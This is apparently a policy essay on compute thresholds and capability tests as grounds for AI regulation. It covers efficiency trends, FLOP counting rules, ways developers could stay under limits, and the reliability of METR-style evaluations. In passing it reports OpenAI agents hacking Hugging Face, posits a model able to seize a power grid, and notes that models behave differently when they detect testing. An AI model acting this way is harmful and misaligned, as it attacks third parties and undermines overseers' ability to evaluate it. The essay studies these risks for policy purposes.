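*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that overall efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Most benchmarks become too easy within a few years or even months, so researchers can rarely compare an old model with a new one on the same test. The paper uses a statistical model that places every AI model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty on one scale. Researchers can then compare two models that never took the same test through other models and tests that link them. Because the method doesn't assume how capability grows with time or compute, they can also use the scores to see how much compute equally capable models needed in different years.

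If the yearly gain is g, an ability that takes C₀ operations today will take C₀ ÷ g^t after t years. The number of operations falls tenfold every log 10 ÷ log g years, which is 1.29 years, or about 15 months, when g is 6. The table shows how much the result depends on g for an ability that takes 10^26 operations at the start.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time until 10^25 is enough | Time until 10^24 is enough | Needed after three years |
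|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times (Patel and Han's small runs) | 43 months | 86 months | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| 3 times | 25 months | 50 months | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 6 times (Ho and colleagues) | 15 months | 31 months | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 10 times | 12 months | 24 months | 1.0 × 10^23 |

Suppose a model trained with 10^26 operations in December 2026 is the first that can take over a power grid without human help. At the sixfold rate, a developer could match it with 10^25 operations by March 2028 and with 10^24 by the summer of 2029. A legislature that wanted its limit to hold for five years without amendment would have to set it at about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, nearly 7,800 times lower than the amount that is dangerous on the day the law passes. MIRI's treaty would begin to require approval at close to that level.

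The sixfold rate is uncertain, partly because the capability scores are rough. Epoch AI gives the original GPT-4 a score of 126, with a range from 115 to 133. The estimate also depends on which models are compared. If the first model to reach some level used a huge training run and mediocre methods, the next efficient model will make progress look faster than it was.

A less obvious problem is that many improvements help large runs more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which one design change makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. This effect could explain part of the gap between Patel and Han's result and the sixfold estimate. It also suggests that the table exaggerates the later stages of the fall, because a developer trying to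 match a 10^26 model with 10^24 operations would get less benefit from some of the new methods.

The compute needed could also fall faster. Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. The sixfold rate describes general ability, and developers could reduce the compute needed for one dangerous skill, such as hacking, much faster if they concentrated their data and reinforcement learning on it.

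### What Anthropic disclosed

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. Public estimates had typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed the same thing on X. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that McCandlish thinks the disclosure matters for both pacing and regulation. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), McCandlish later clarified that the totals include reinforcement learning and other post-training.

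Kaplan also predicted, as 机器之心 summarises it, that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in a single training run, even if nothing restricted its internal research. Kaplan's reason is that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in ability. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A company can therefore depend on enormous amounts of compute without training any single model above the legal threshold.

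In its disclosure, Anthropic said "most" without naming the models or giving a figure for any of them. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply to backslashN that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10^26. If they did, the limit still picks out the top of Anthropic's range. Nesov also guesses that one of the smaller Opus models learned partly from Mythos, in which case its own training compute would understate the compute behind its abilities. The disclosure also covers only released models. Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 186.3 on the company's capability index in November, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its best released model at the time.

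The disclosure also doesn't show how far below 10^26 the other models were. A 10^25 rule would cover a model at 9 × 10^25 but not one at 9 × 10^24.

Even so, the disclosure shows how little outsiders know about training compute. Nesov had guessed that the Opus 4 models took 3 × 10^26 operations, and revised the guess downward. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI* thought Mythos might be among the first models large enough to make good use of 10^27. Four days before Kaplan's article, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, also put leading models at roughly 10^27, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). A legislature relying on such estimates could set a limit it thought was well below the compute used for leading models and still miss most of one leading company's new models.

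According to 机器之心, Anthropic has called since June 2026 for lowering the compute threshold for large developers to 10^25. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the company's draft federal bill also treats models above 10^25 as frontier systems. Sacks objects that this would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley and help well-funded laboratories against smaller rivals. Exempting small developers would meet that objection in a reporting law, but not in a ban.

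The decay calculation suggests that 10^25 is not especially strict. Biden's order adopted 10^26 in October 2023. A developer in December 2026 could match a 10^26 model from that time with about 4 × 10^23 operations at a sixfold yearly gain, or about 3 × 10^24 at a threefold gain. Measured by ability, Anthropic's limit would therefore be looser than the 2023 limit was when new. That doesn't make it too loose, because nobody had tied the 2023 figure to a particular danger.

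### The Hugging Face break-in

The Hugging Face break-in looks like a clear case of a 10^26 rule missing a dangerous model. OpenAI's agents attacked a real company, but SB 53, which uses that figure, did not cover the incident (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called the omission a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the hack (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

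But an incident can fall outside SB 53 for reasons unrelated to compute. Under one part of the law's definition, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A break-in at a software company could fall short of that, whatever the model's size. The case is evidence against the 10^26 threshold only if the research model that did most of the damage took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. If it took more, the problem was what the law required companies to report, and lowering the compute limit would not have helped.

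### Whether a lower or falling limit can work

Defenders of compute limits can accept nearly all of this. Better methods help everyone, including the developer with the most chips, so new dangers should still tend to appear first in the largest training runs. If the amount of compute needed to train a dangerous system falls each year, the legal limit can fall too.

Nesov gives an example of this in a reply to backslashN. Suppose the first version of Fable took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and the methods developed since are about three times as efficient. Building an equally capable model would still take 10^26 operations, and matching the latest version would take more. The original training compute and the efficiency gain are both guesses, but they illustrate how a model can take much less compute to reproduce and still be out of reach for most developers.

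A fixed compute limit would not stop most AI progress. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60% or 80% of progress to better algorithms and the rest to larger training runs and more spending on data. Freezing the size of training runs would stop only part of that remainder. Defenders of compute limits therefore need a limit that falls about as fast as algorithms become more efficient.

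Suppose again that 10^26 operations are enough to train a dangerous model at the end of 2026. The figures below show how low the compute limit would have to go, with no safety margin. The costs use Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices.

| End of year | Limit needed if efficiency doubles yearly | Cost of a run at that limit | Limit needed at a sixfold yearly gain | Cost of a run at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
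| 2027 | 5 × 10^25 | $35 million | 1.7 × 10^25 | $12 million |
| 2028 | 2.5 × 10^25 | $18 million | 2.8 × 10^24 | $1.9 million |
| 2029 | 1.3 × 10^25 | $9 million | 4.6 × 10^23 | $320,000 |

If efficiency doubles each year, the limit stays fairly high until the end of the decade and mainly affects companies with large budgets. At the sixfold rate, by 2029 it would forbid training runs that a university department could pay for. Secret projects would also become easier. backslashN worries that plans for international agreements assume governments can monitor every cluster large enough to be dangerous, and that smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be dangerous too.

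*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. The limit needed by then at the sixfold rate would be lower than 10^25 and would cover more models. There are fewer developers than models, since most developers train several, but the number of developers is also growing quickly. In Epoch AI's scores up to December 2025, ten developers had a model at or above the level of the original GPT-4, released less than three years earlier. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 appeared in December 2024, and within a year six other developers had matched its score. Three of them were the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, all of which let people download models at that level.

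Those counts are a minimum, because a falling limit would also cover developers whose models never reach the dangerous level. The regulator has to set the limit for the most efficient developer in the world. At the sixfold rate, a company still using 2026 methods at the end of 2028 would need 36 times the legal limit to build anything dangerous, but the same limit would apply to it. The leading developer's methods are trade secrets, so the regulator would have to guess where the limit should be and would probably add a margin. At the sixfold rate, a tenfold margin would make the whole schedule another 15 months earlier.

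Tying the limit to the largest training run so far can reduce the number of models it covers. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that a threshold covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest run would capture only about 14 to 16 models a year. But this threshold rises as training runs grow, while the compute needed for a given dangerous capability falls. Like Hooker's yearly ranking, it therefore suits audits better than a ban.

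A falling limit therefore seems workable as a ban on the largest training runs for a few years, or longer if efficiency improves slowly. If it improves at the sixfold rate, the limit soon either bans ordinary AI development or fails to cover dangerous systems.

### What data would settle the question

Most of this disagreement is about quantities that companies could measure. For each model, including unreleased ones, a developer could report the number of operations used in pretraining and in later training, the compute used to train any larger model it learned from, and the date. The developer could also report results from tests of specific dangerous abilities and how much compute was allowed for each task.

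With those figures, anyone could take one ability, such as writing working attacks on well-defended software, and compare the smallest training run that produced it with the largest run that did not. If every model with the ability used more compute than every model without it, a limit set between the two groups would ban all the models with the ability and no others. If the groups overlap, anyone could count how many harmless models a given limit would ban and how many dangerous ones it would allow. Repeating the comparison each year would show how fast the limit has to fall to keep up with that specific danger rather than with general ability.

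Some of the data is already public. Epoch AI's table lists scores and dates for more than a hundred models, but not their training compute. Anthropic has published both loss and capability scores for many of its models, so adding a compute figure for each would be a small step. Its published figures on compute allocation cover the company as a whole and aren't broken down by model. Companies may resist publishing compute figures, because a rival could combine them with capability scores to work out how efficient a company's methods are. Companies could instead give the figures to a regulator in confidence, and the regulator could publish only the trend.

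Independent researchers could also repeat Patel and Han's experiment at a larger scale, using tests of dangerous abilities instead of easy benchmarks. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a run of 10^23 operations costs about $70,000, so training every combination of seven yearly recipes and seven yearly datasets would cost around $3.4 million. These runs would be ten thousand times the scale of the originals and would better show whether improvements depend on scale. The experiment would still measure only public methods, which may be well behind those of the leading companies.

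## Whether training compute can be counted and checked before a run

Compute figures would be useful only if all developers counted the same operations and somebody could check the totals. Heim and Koessler rated training compute as easy to measure and easy for outsiders to verify, and much of the case for a compute limit depends on those ratings. The arithmetic is simple, but a law has to specify which operations to count, and an outsider has to guess some of the inputs.

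### Two ways to count

One method starts from the model. For each token of training text, a language model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. This gives

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training compute, measured in FLOP, is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens. A model with 10^12 parameters therefore reaches 10^26 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. For models that use only part of their network for each token, Erben and colleagues count only the active parameters.

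The other method starts from the hardware:

C = N × H × U × L

Training compute is N × H × U × L, where N is the number of chips, H is the peak speed of each chip, U is utilisation (the share of peak speed achieved) and L is the length of the run in seconds. According to Erben and colleagues, an H100 peaks at close to 10^15 operations per second in the usual 16-bit format, and training typically achieves 20% to 60% of that. At 40%, each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, so a run of 10^26 operations takes about 29,000 chips for 100 days. A run of 10^24 operations takes about 290 chips for the same period.

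Developers know all these inputs. An outsider who knows only that a company used 29,000 H100s for 100 days has to guess the utilisation, and typical values give a total between 5 × 10^25 and 1.5 × 10^26 operations. If the company used an 8-bit format, which roughly doubles a chip's speed, the total could be as high as 3 × 10^26.

### Which operations belong in the total

Erben and colleagues found no standard method for measuring compute across different model designs and ways of training. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) provide one for the EU. Under these guidelines, developers should generally count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, and always count any that directly updates its parameters. The table shows how this applies to the main unclear cases.

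| Item | The Commission's rule | Remaining doubt or disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Falls under the general rule; training a separate model to grade answers does not count | No specific rule for the answers a model generates while it learns |
| Synthetic data (text written by models) | Generating it counts, including any the developer discards, unless the data is public | Erben and colleagues would leave it out, because other models can reuse the data |
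| Discarded runs | Do not count if people only learned lessons from them | Under a training ban, a discarded run could itself be an offence |
| Merged models | Compute for all the combined models counts | Erben and colleagues would sometimes count only the largest |
| Number precision | Every operation counts equally | Unclear for designs that mostly avoid floating-point arithmetic |

These choices can change the total several times over. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers and learns from the results. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. If a model writes 100 answers of equal length and the developer trains it on the best 10, writing takes 200 units of computation and training takes 60. The Commission's rule for private synthetic data would count all 260, and its general rule seems to support the same count for reinforcement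 learning. A company that counted only the training would report less than a quarter of that.

Merging models can make an even bigger difference to the count. If a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 operations, into one larger model, the European Commission would count 10^26 operations. Erben and colleagues would count 10^25, because they think such combinations mostly draw on abilities the models already have. They concede that a developer could exploit their method by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones.

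Counting every operation equally works well for common number formats. Erben and colleagues say that, with the same number of operations, a model trained in 32-bit arithmetic does only marginally better than one trained in 16-bit. A design called BitNet is harder to handle because it replaces most multiplications with additions on one-bit numbers. Erben and colleagues estimate from its energy use that the factor of 6 in the first formula could fall to 0.16, which would reduce a count of 10^26 operations to less than 3 × 10^24. However, energy use is a questionable substitute for a count of operations. Biden's 2023 order covered "integer or floating-point operations", while the EU's Act mentions only floating-point operations, so a developer using integers might argue that its operations don't count under the Act.

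### Error and later changes

The European Commission accepts either formula, or any other method, as long as the developer believes its estimate is accurate to within 30%. A company that estimates 8 × 10^25 operations might use 1.04 × 10^26. To be sure of staying below 10^26, it would have to aim for no more than about 7.7 × 10^25. A 30% error is small compared with the pace of progress. If the efficiency of training methods improves sixfold a year, it rises by 30% in less than two months.

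A developer can also keep a running total and stop training before it reaches the limit. But the total can keep growing after release, because the Commission treats a company's later work on a model as part of the same model. If a company finishes a model at 9 × 10^25 FLOP and uses another 10^24 FLOP on updates each month, the total will reach 10^26 FLOP after ten months.

These rules appear to be unchanged since 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) mentions guidelines published in April and July 2026, but it describes the same test for a general-purpose model as in 2025, 10^23 operations. The Commission can easily change its guidelines. According to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, it raised this threshold tenfold between the draft and the final text. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the guidelines are not legally binding and that only the EU's Court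 of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act. Non-binding guidelines are tolerable for a reporting duty, but a criminal ban would need binding counting rules, because a change in what counts could make a lawful run illegal.

### Models built from other models

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes legally responsible for the result when the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original took 3 × 10^26 operations, another company can add up to 10^26 before it becomes responsible. If that company can neither find out nor estimate the original figure, the threshold for a systemic-risk model becomes a third of the EU's limit, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which is thirty times lower than the threshold in this example.

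The Commission expects few modifications to reach a third of the original compute for now. As worded, the rule also seems to let modifications add up without any company becoming responsible. If three companies each added 30% of the original compute, the total would nearly double.

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, would count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, whether in one step or several. Biden's order, which was in force when they wrote, didn't specify whether fine-tuning counted. Their 15% figure comes from a scaling law. They put the random variation in loss at about 1%, so they treat a 2% reduction in loss as the smallest that is clearly real. Under the scaling law, a 2% reduction takes 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times as much compute, an increase of 14.4%.

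This is a reasonable way to tell continued training from minor adjustment, but it measures general ability, and a developer can add a particular skill with far less compute. Erben and colleagues describe training a model with 405 billion parameters on pairs of better and worse answers, which took about 5 × 10^20 operations, roughly 80,000 times fewer than the original training. The average test score rose only from 58.2 to 61.2, but Erben and colleagues warn that such methods can strengthen specific abilities much more, including some that matter for serious risks.

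Pistillo and Villalobos also examine three techniques that let a developer stay below a limit without giving up much capability.

| Technique | How it works | Estimated saving in training compute | Proposed legal remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model reuse | A new model learns from an existing one, for example by distillation | Up to about tenfold | Cover the new model if its teacher is above the limit, or lower the limit tenfold |
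| Model expansion | The developer adds untrained parameters to a trained model and continues training | 20% to 76% | Lower a limit of 10^26 to 5 × 10^25, or to 2 × 10^25 to be cautious |
| Extra inference | The finished model spends more computation on each request | About a hundredfold, for 100 to 1,000 times the usual computation per request | Add the equivalent amount of training compute to the total |

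The European Commission adopted none of these remedies in its guidelines. The guidelines exclude the compute used to train a distilled model's teacher but include the compute behind any weights that a developer reuses, so a company can't hide a large run by training a small model first and then expanding it. But in one experiment that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, an expanded model needed only about half the compute to match an ordinary one. The small model took 1% of the total compute, so counting it barely reduces the saving.

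Most of the remedies would make a compute limit less certain, because the law would have to estimate how much compute a technique saved. The tenfold figure for model reuse is a rough average. One distillation experiment saved 60% of the compute, while another developer used 50 times less. Extra inference is the hardest to include, because users decide how much to use only after training ends. The remedy best suited to a ban is to cover any model trained with a teacher model that exceeds the limit. A developer knows before the run whether it will use such a teacher, and nobody has to estimate a saving, but the developer could still hide the teacher.

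### Training in several places

Outside checks often look for large groups of chips, but developers could avoid them by spreading one run across several data centres, as Ball pointed out in an autumn 2024 essay for Hyperdimensional. SB 1047 would have made data centres identify any customer using enough compute to train a covered model. A developer could split a run of 10^26 operations among four sites, each using about 7,200 chips for 100 days. Each site would perform 2.5 × 10^25 operations, so none would have a duty to identify the customer.

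Splitting a run is difficult because the chips must keep exchanging updates to the model, and the speed of light limits how fast distant sites can do this. Ball did not know how many sites could share a run, or whether they could have different owners or use different kinds of chips. The essay's evidence is mostly about incentives. Large companies want to pool their data centres, universities want to share scarce chips, and Chinese developers want to get more from the chips they can still obtain under American export controls. Ball considered training on thousands of sites conceivable and training on millions of home computers unlikely, but none of this shows that anyone could secretly train a frontier model this way.

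Splitting a training run across several sites doesn't change the total compute counted under the law, and an inspector with a company's complete records could still add up the compute used at each site. Splitting mainly helps developers who don't declare their runs. Regulators could require every cloud company to report each customer's use and then add up the reports, but a developer could avoid detection by renting through several shell companies or using its own data centres.

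A rule based on cluster size can miss a large run even at a single site. Biden's order set the reporting threshold for clusters at 10^20 operations per second, which is the peak speed of about 100,000 H100s. The 29,000 chips in the earlier example are less than a third of that number, but they would reach 10^26 operations in 100 days.

### Forecasts, records and outside checks

Forecasting is the best-established part of the process. Developers already estimate their compute to budget for it, and those that expect to exceed 10^25 FLOP must explain to the European Commission how they estimated it. Erben and colleagues think developers usually know one to three weeks before the final pretraining run that they will cross the threshold. That is short notice for a regulator who has to approve the run. A forecast can also prove too low if the company later decides to do more reinforcement learning.

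Developers can also keep accurate records during the run. The Commission expects companies whose forecasts are below the limit to keep monitoring their use of compute, and some developers publish the total chip-hours for a model. The records are less clear when a chip does several jobs at once because, according to Erben and colleagues, utilisation figures can't be used to separate training from the other work. A company that trains on answers from a rival's model also can't log the computation that the rival's chips did to produce them.

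Outside checking is much less developed. The EU has had legal powers for some of it since August 2026. Until then, the Commission's AI Office had relied mainly on technical discussions with companies, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. The office sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office expected developers to have already checked whether their models met the criteria for systemic risk. The office has also launched a whistleblower tool.

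Erben and colleagues propose that developers report the results of both formulas as a check on the declared figure. Suppose a company declares 9 × 10^25 operations, based on 10^12 parameters and 15 trillion tokens, and says it used 40,000 H100s for 100 days. At 40% utilisation, those chips would have performed about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. The gap could mean that the declaration is false or that utilisation was only 26%, which is well within the usual range. An inspector would need the company's logs to tell which.

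Finding undeclared runs is harder, and most methods for doing so are still proposals. Erben and colleagues suggest identity checks on large cloud customers, a register of big clusters, and investigations of models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. They think comprehensive verification probably isn't feasible without new laws or international agreements, and they say it is unclear whether the EU's Act lets regulators obtain cloud companies' data. Judging by performance would also cast suspicion on efficient developers. Public estimates of Anthropic's training compute were typically too high, so the company's true figures might have looked like under-reporting.

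Even public models are hard for outsiders to classify. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models at the 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models and another 126 that might exceed it. The developers of those 126 can presumably tell whether their models exceed it, and a Commission spokesperson called the test fairly straightforward for companies to apply.

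### How low a checkable limit can go

Lower compute limits are harder to check. The figures below assume that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 to buy, which is MIRI's 2025 price.

| Limit | Chips needed for a 100-day run | Cost of the chips | Time on a cluster of 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 29,000 | $900 million | 29 days |
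| 10^25 | 2,900 | $90 million | 3 days |
| 10^24 | 290 | $9 million | 7 hours |

A limit of 10^26 operations would provide most of the certainty that supporters of compute limits claim. Once a law defines which computation counts, a developer can tell in advance whether a run is legal, unless the planned total is close to the limit. Few organisations own enough chips for such a run, so inspectors could concentrate on those organisations and their records. Without access to the records, outsiders would still be unsure whether a run had crossed the limit if its total was within a few times that figure, so a ban at this level would need to give inspectors a right to see them.

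At 10^24, where MIRI would set its ban, a developer can count compute just as accurately, but checking the count is much harder. Regulators would have to find clusters of a few hundred chips anywhere in the world. They would also have to monitor large companies' chip use hour by hour, since xAI's Memphis cluster, which had 100,000 H100s in 2024, could complete a forbidden run overnight. MIRI accepts the need for such monitoring and would exempt only very small clusters. Regulators could probably check a limit of 10^25 at well-known companies, but not among everyone able to buy or rent 2,900 chips.

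This is a particular problem for a limit that falls over time to account for better training methods. At the sixfold annual rate, such a limit would drop from 10^26 to about 2.8 × 10^24 in two years, and a 100-day run of that size needs only about 800 chips.

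## Whether capability tests are reliable enough to support a ban

As training methods improve, a compute limit has to be lowered to keep up, and it soon becomes too low to check. A lasting ban would therefore probably have to rely on capability tests at some point, and a regulator would then need to establish what a particular model can do.

Today's tests are much better at proving that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. When OpenAI's Astra built a working attack on a well-defended browser, it proved that it had the ability, and a regulator could repeat that demonstration for a judge. If Astra had failed, the cause might have been the tools, settings or instructions the testers gave it. Some models also behave differently when they can tell they're being tested. A regulator could therefore use current tests to ban models that have shown a forbidden ability, at least where testers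 can demonstrate it safely, which they can't for releasing a pathogen. It is much harder to justify clearing a model because it didn't show the ability in a test.

### How the set-up changes the score

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. A law banning models that score above 80% would therefore ban Astra only if the test used the adapted set-up.

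ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference between the standard and adapted set-ups, using results for an earlier version of the model. In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted set-up also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Testers can also set the model's level of reasoning effort.

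| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The same trained model's standard scores range from 17.5% to 62.7%, and it scored worse with a little reasoning than with none. Skill at these games is not dangerous, but tests of hacking or laboratory planning also take many steps, so the same choices, such as how much reasoning to allow, could affect their results.

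The set-up also affects comparisons with people, which the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would require. People can solve every ARC-AGI-3 game. With the adapted set-up, the model solved nearly all of them and used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. With the standard set-up, it fell well short of solving them all. Whether a court found that the model exceeds human performance at these games would therefore depend on the set-up. ARC Prize considers both legitimate. The standard set-up compares models on equal terms, while the adapted one measures what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. A ban should use the adapted set-up, because an attacker would use those features too.

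OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the company discovered this effect. GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores puzzled its developers because the model had already solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI had a commercial reason to look for the cause, since a higher score is good publicity. A developer whose model could be banned for scoring high might leave a low score unexplained.

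A legislature could fix the test set-up in law, which would make results repeatable but would allow a model that is dangerous only under a different set-up. It could instead judge each model by the best result anyone has achieved with it. A model could then become illegal months after release if an outsider got a higher score with a new set-up, so the legislature would need to decide what happens to copies already in use.

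### When models outgrow the tests

METR's time horizon is one of the best-known measures of how much an AI system can do alone. It is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a wide confidence interval. Sixteen hours was the top of the range METR's tasks could measure.

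The available tasks limit how much capability the tests can measure. According to METR (2026), there are only about 230 tasks, which take people from one second to more than 20 hours, and none takes longer than 30 hours. Longer tasks are expensive to make because skilled people have to attempt them first to see how long they take. The choice of tasks alone often leaves an estimate uncertain by a factor of two in either direction.

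The estimates are also imprecise below the ceiling. METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. If a law banned models with a time horizon above ten hours, the best estimate for Opus 4.5 would be less than half the limit, but the model's true time horizon could still exceed it.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, found that the overall trend is much more robust than the figures for individual models. The estimated doubling time for horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But METR leaves out people's failed attempts at the tasks, and including them raised models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A model measured at seven hours would then come out at between 9 and 10.3 hours, so it could cross a ten-hour limit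 without any change to the model. A ban has to classify individual models, so it would depend on the less robust figures. The trend is more useful for forecasting when models will reach a forbidden level.

Testers couldn't put an upper bound on the next Mythos model's capabilities either. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model evaluated by METR had solved. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate multi-week frontier research projects, but it based that judgement on past trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic as well as the tests. Anthropic has the same problem with its own tests. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated, meaning models scored too near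 the top for the tests to tell them apart.

A saturated test can still prove a model exceeds a capability threshold if the threshold is low enough. But the abilities that most worry supporters of a ban are more advanced than those required by the hardest test tasks anyone has built.

### Whether capability has a scale

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has consistent units. One degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the scale, but one more point on a benchmark can represent a tiny improvement or a huge one. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is not 50% better at mathematics than someone who gets 4.

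Combining many benchmarks into an index doesn't solve this. The Epoch Capabilities Index assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty, D:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here α measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If α is 1, a rise in score from 50% to 73% and a rise from 95% to 98% each count as one unit of capability. Lewis points out that the two gains are equal because of the chosen formula. Other curves can fit the benchmark results just as well and would imply different gains.

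A legal limit doesn't need equal units, though. Examiners set pass marks without knowing whether the gap between 40 and 50 equals the gap between 80 and 90, and Lewis accepts that a higher benchmark score usually indicates a better model. Unequal units are a bigger problem for safety margins. If a law required developers to stop one unit short of the dangerous level, then under the formula above they would stop 23 percentage points below a dangerous level of 73% but only 3 points below one of 98%. The lack of an agreed scale also makes it unclear how much acceleration counts as "greatly" in phrases like "greatly accelerate".

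Legislators can avoid much of this by naming a concrete accomplishment, such as taking control of a specified kind of computer system without help. Testers don't need a general scale of hacking ability to see whether a model has done that.

### What the error rates would mean

If a model fails at a dangerous task in all 60 of the testers' trials, its true success rate could still be as high as about 5%, at 95% confidence. A model that succeeds 4.9% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing 60 times in a row (0.951^60 ≈ 0.05).

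At a 5% success rate, an attacker who ran the model 100 times would have a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. To bring the upper bound down to 0.1%, testers would need about 3,000 attempts with no successes. Even that result would hold only for the same kind of task with the same set-up, and only if the attempts were independent.

The other calculation is for a test that sorts models into dangerous and harmless. Suppose an agency tests 100 models, 5 of them dangerous. The test flags 90% of dangerous models (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of harmless ones (its specificity). On average, the results would be as follows.

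| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Harmless | 4.75 | 90.25 | 95 |

The test is right about most models, but about half of those it flags are harmless because harmless models far outnumber dangerous ones. If the agency could first narrow the group to 20 models while keeping all 5 dangerous ones, only about 14% of the flagged models would be harmless. This is a good reason to filter models by compute first, although the filter could miss small distilled models.

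Whether a test this accurate is good enough depends on how the results are used. Even though half the models it flags are harmless, an agency could reasonably refuse permission to all of them if a dangerous model would do even slightly more harm than a harmless one would do good, but a prosecutor couldn't convict anyone on such a flag.

About one in 180 models that pass the test is dangerous, which is too many if the possible harm is extreme. If a dangerous model would do more than about 180 times as much harm as a harmless one does good, the agency should refuse even the models that pass. Someone who fears extinction would need a far more sensitive test before allowing any model because it passed.

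The figures of 90% and 95% are invented, and no agency could replace them with real ones today. To measure a test's sensitivity, researchers need models they already know to be dangerous.

### What METR could conclude

Evaluators can look at more than test scores, and METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic show how much that helps. For an October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had limited access and worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

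METR had much better access for two documents it published on November 5. Both concern how much AI is speeding up AI research, the first trait on the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act's list of precursors. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 15 was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

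Under a ban, the second finding would matter more than the first because the legal question would be whether the models had crossed the threshold. Evaluators with extensive private data could say only that this was plausible, so the models' legality would depend on who had the burden of proof, even though both sides agreed that the risk was low. The evaluators' conclusion also came 16 weeks after the date it described.

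More data might not have settled the matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain how to combine it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so outsiders can read METR's main conclusions but can't fully check them.

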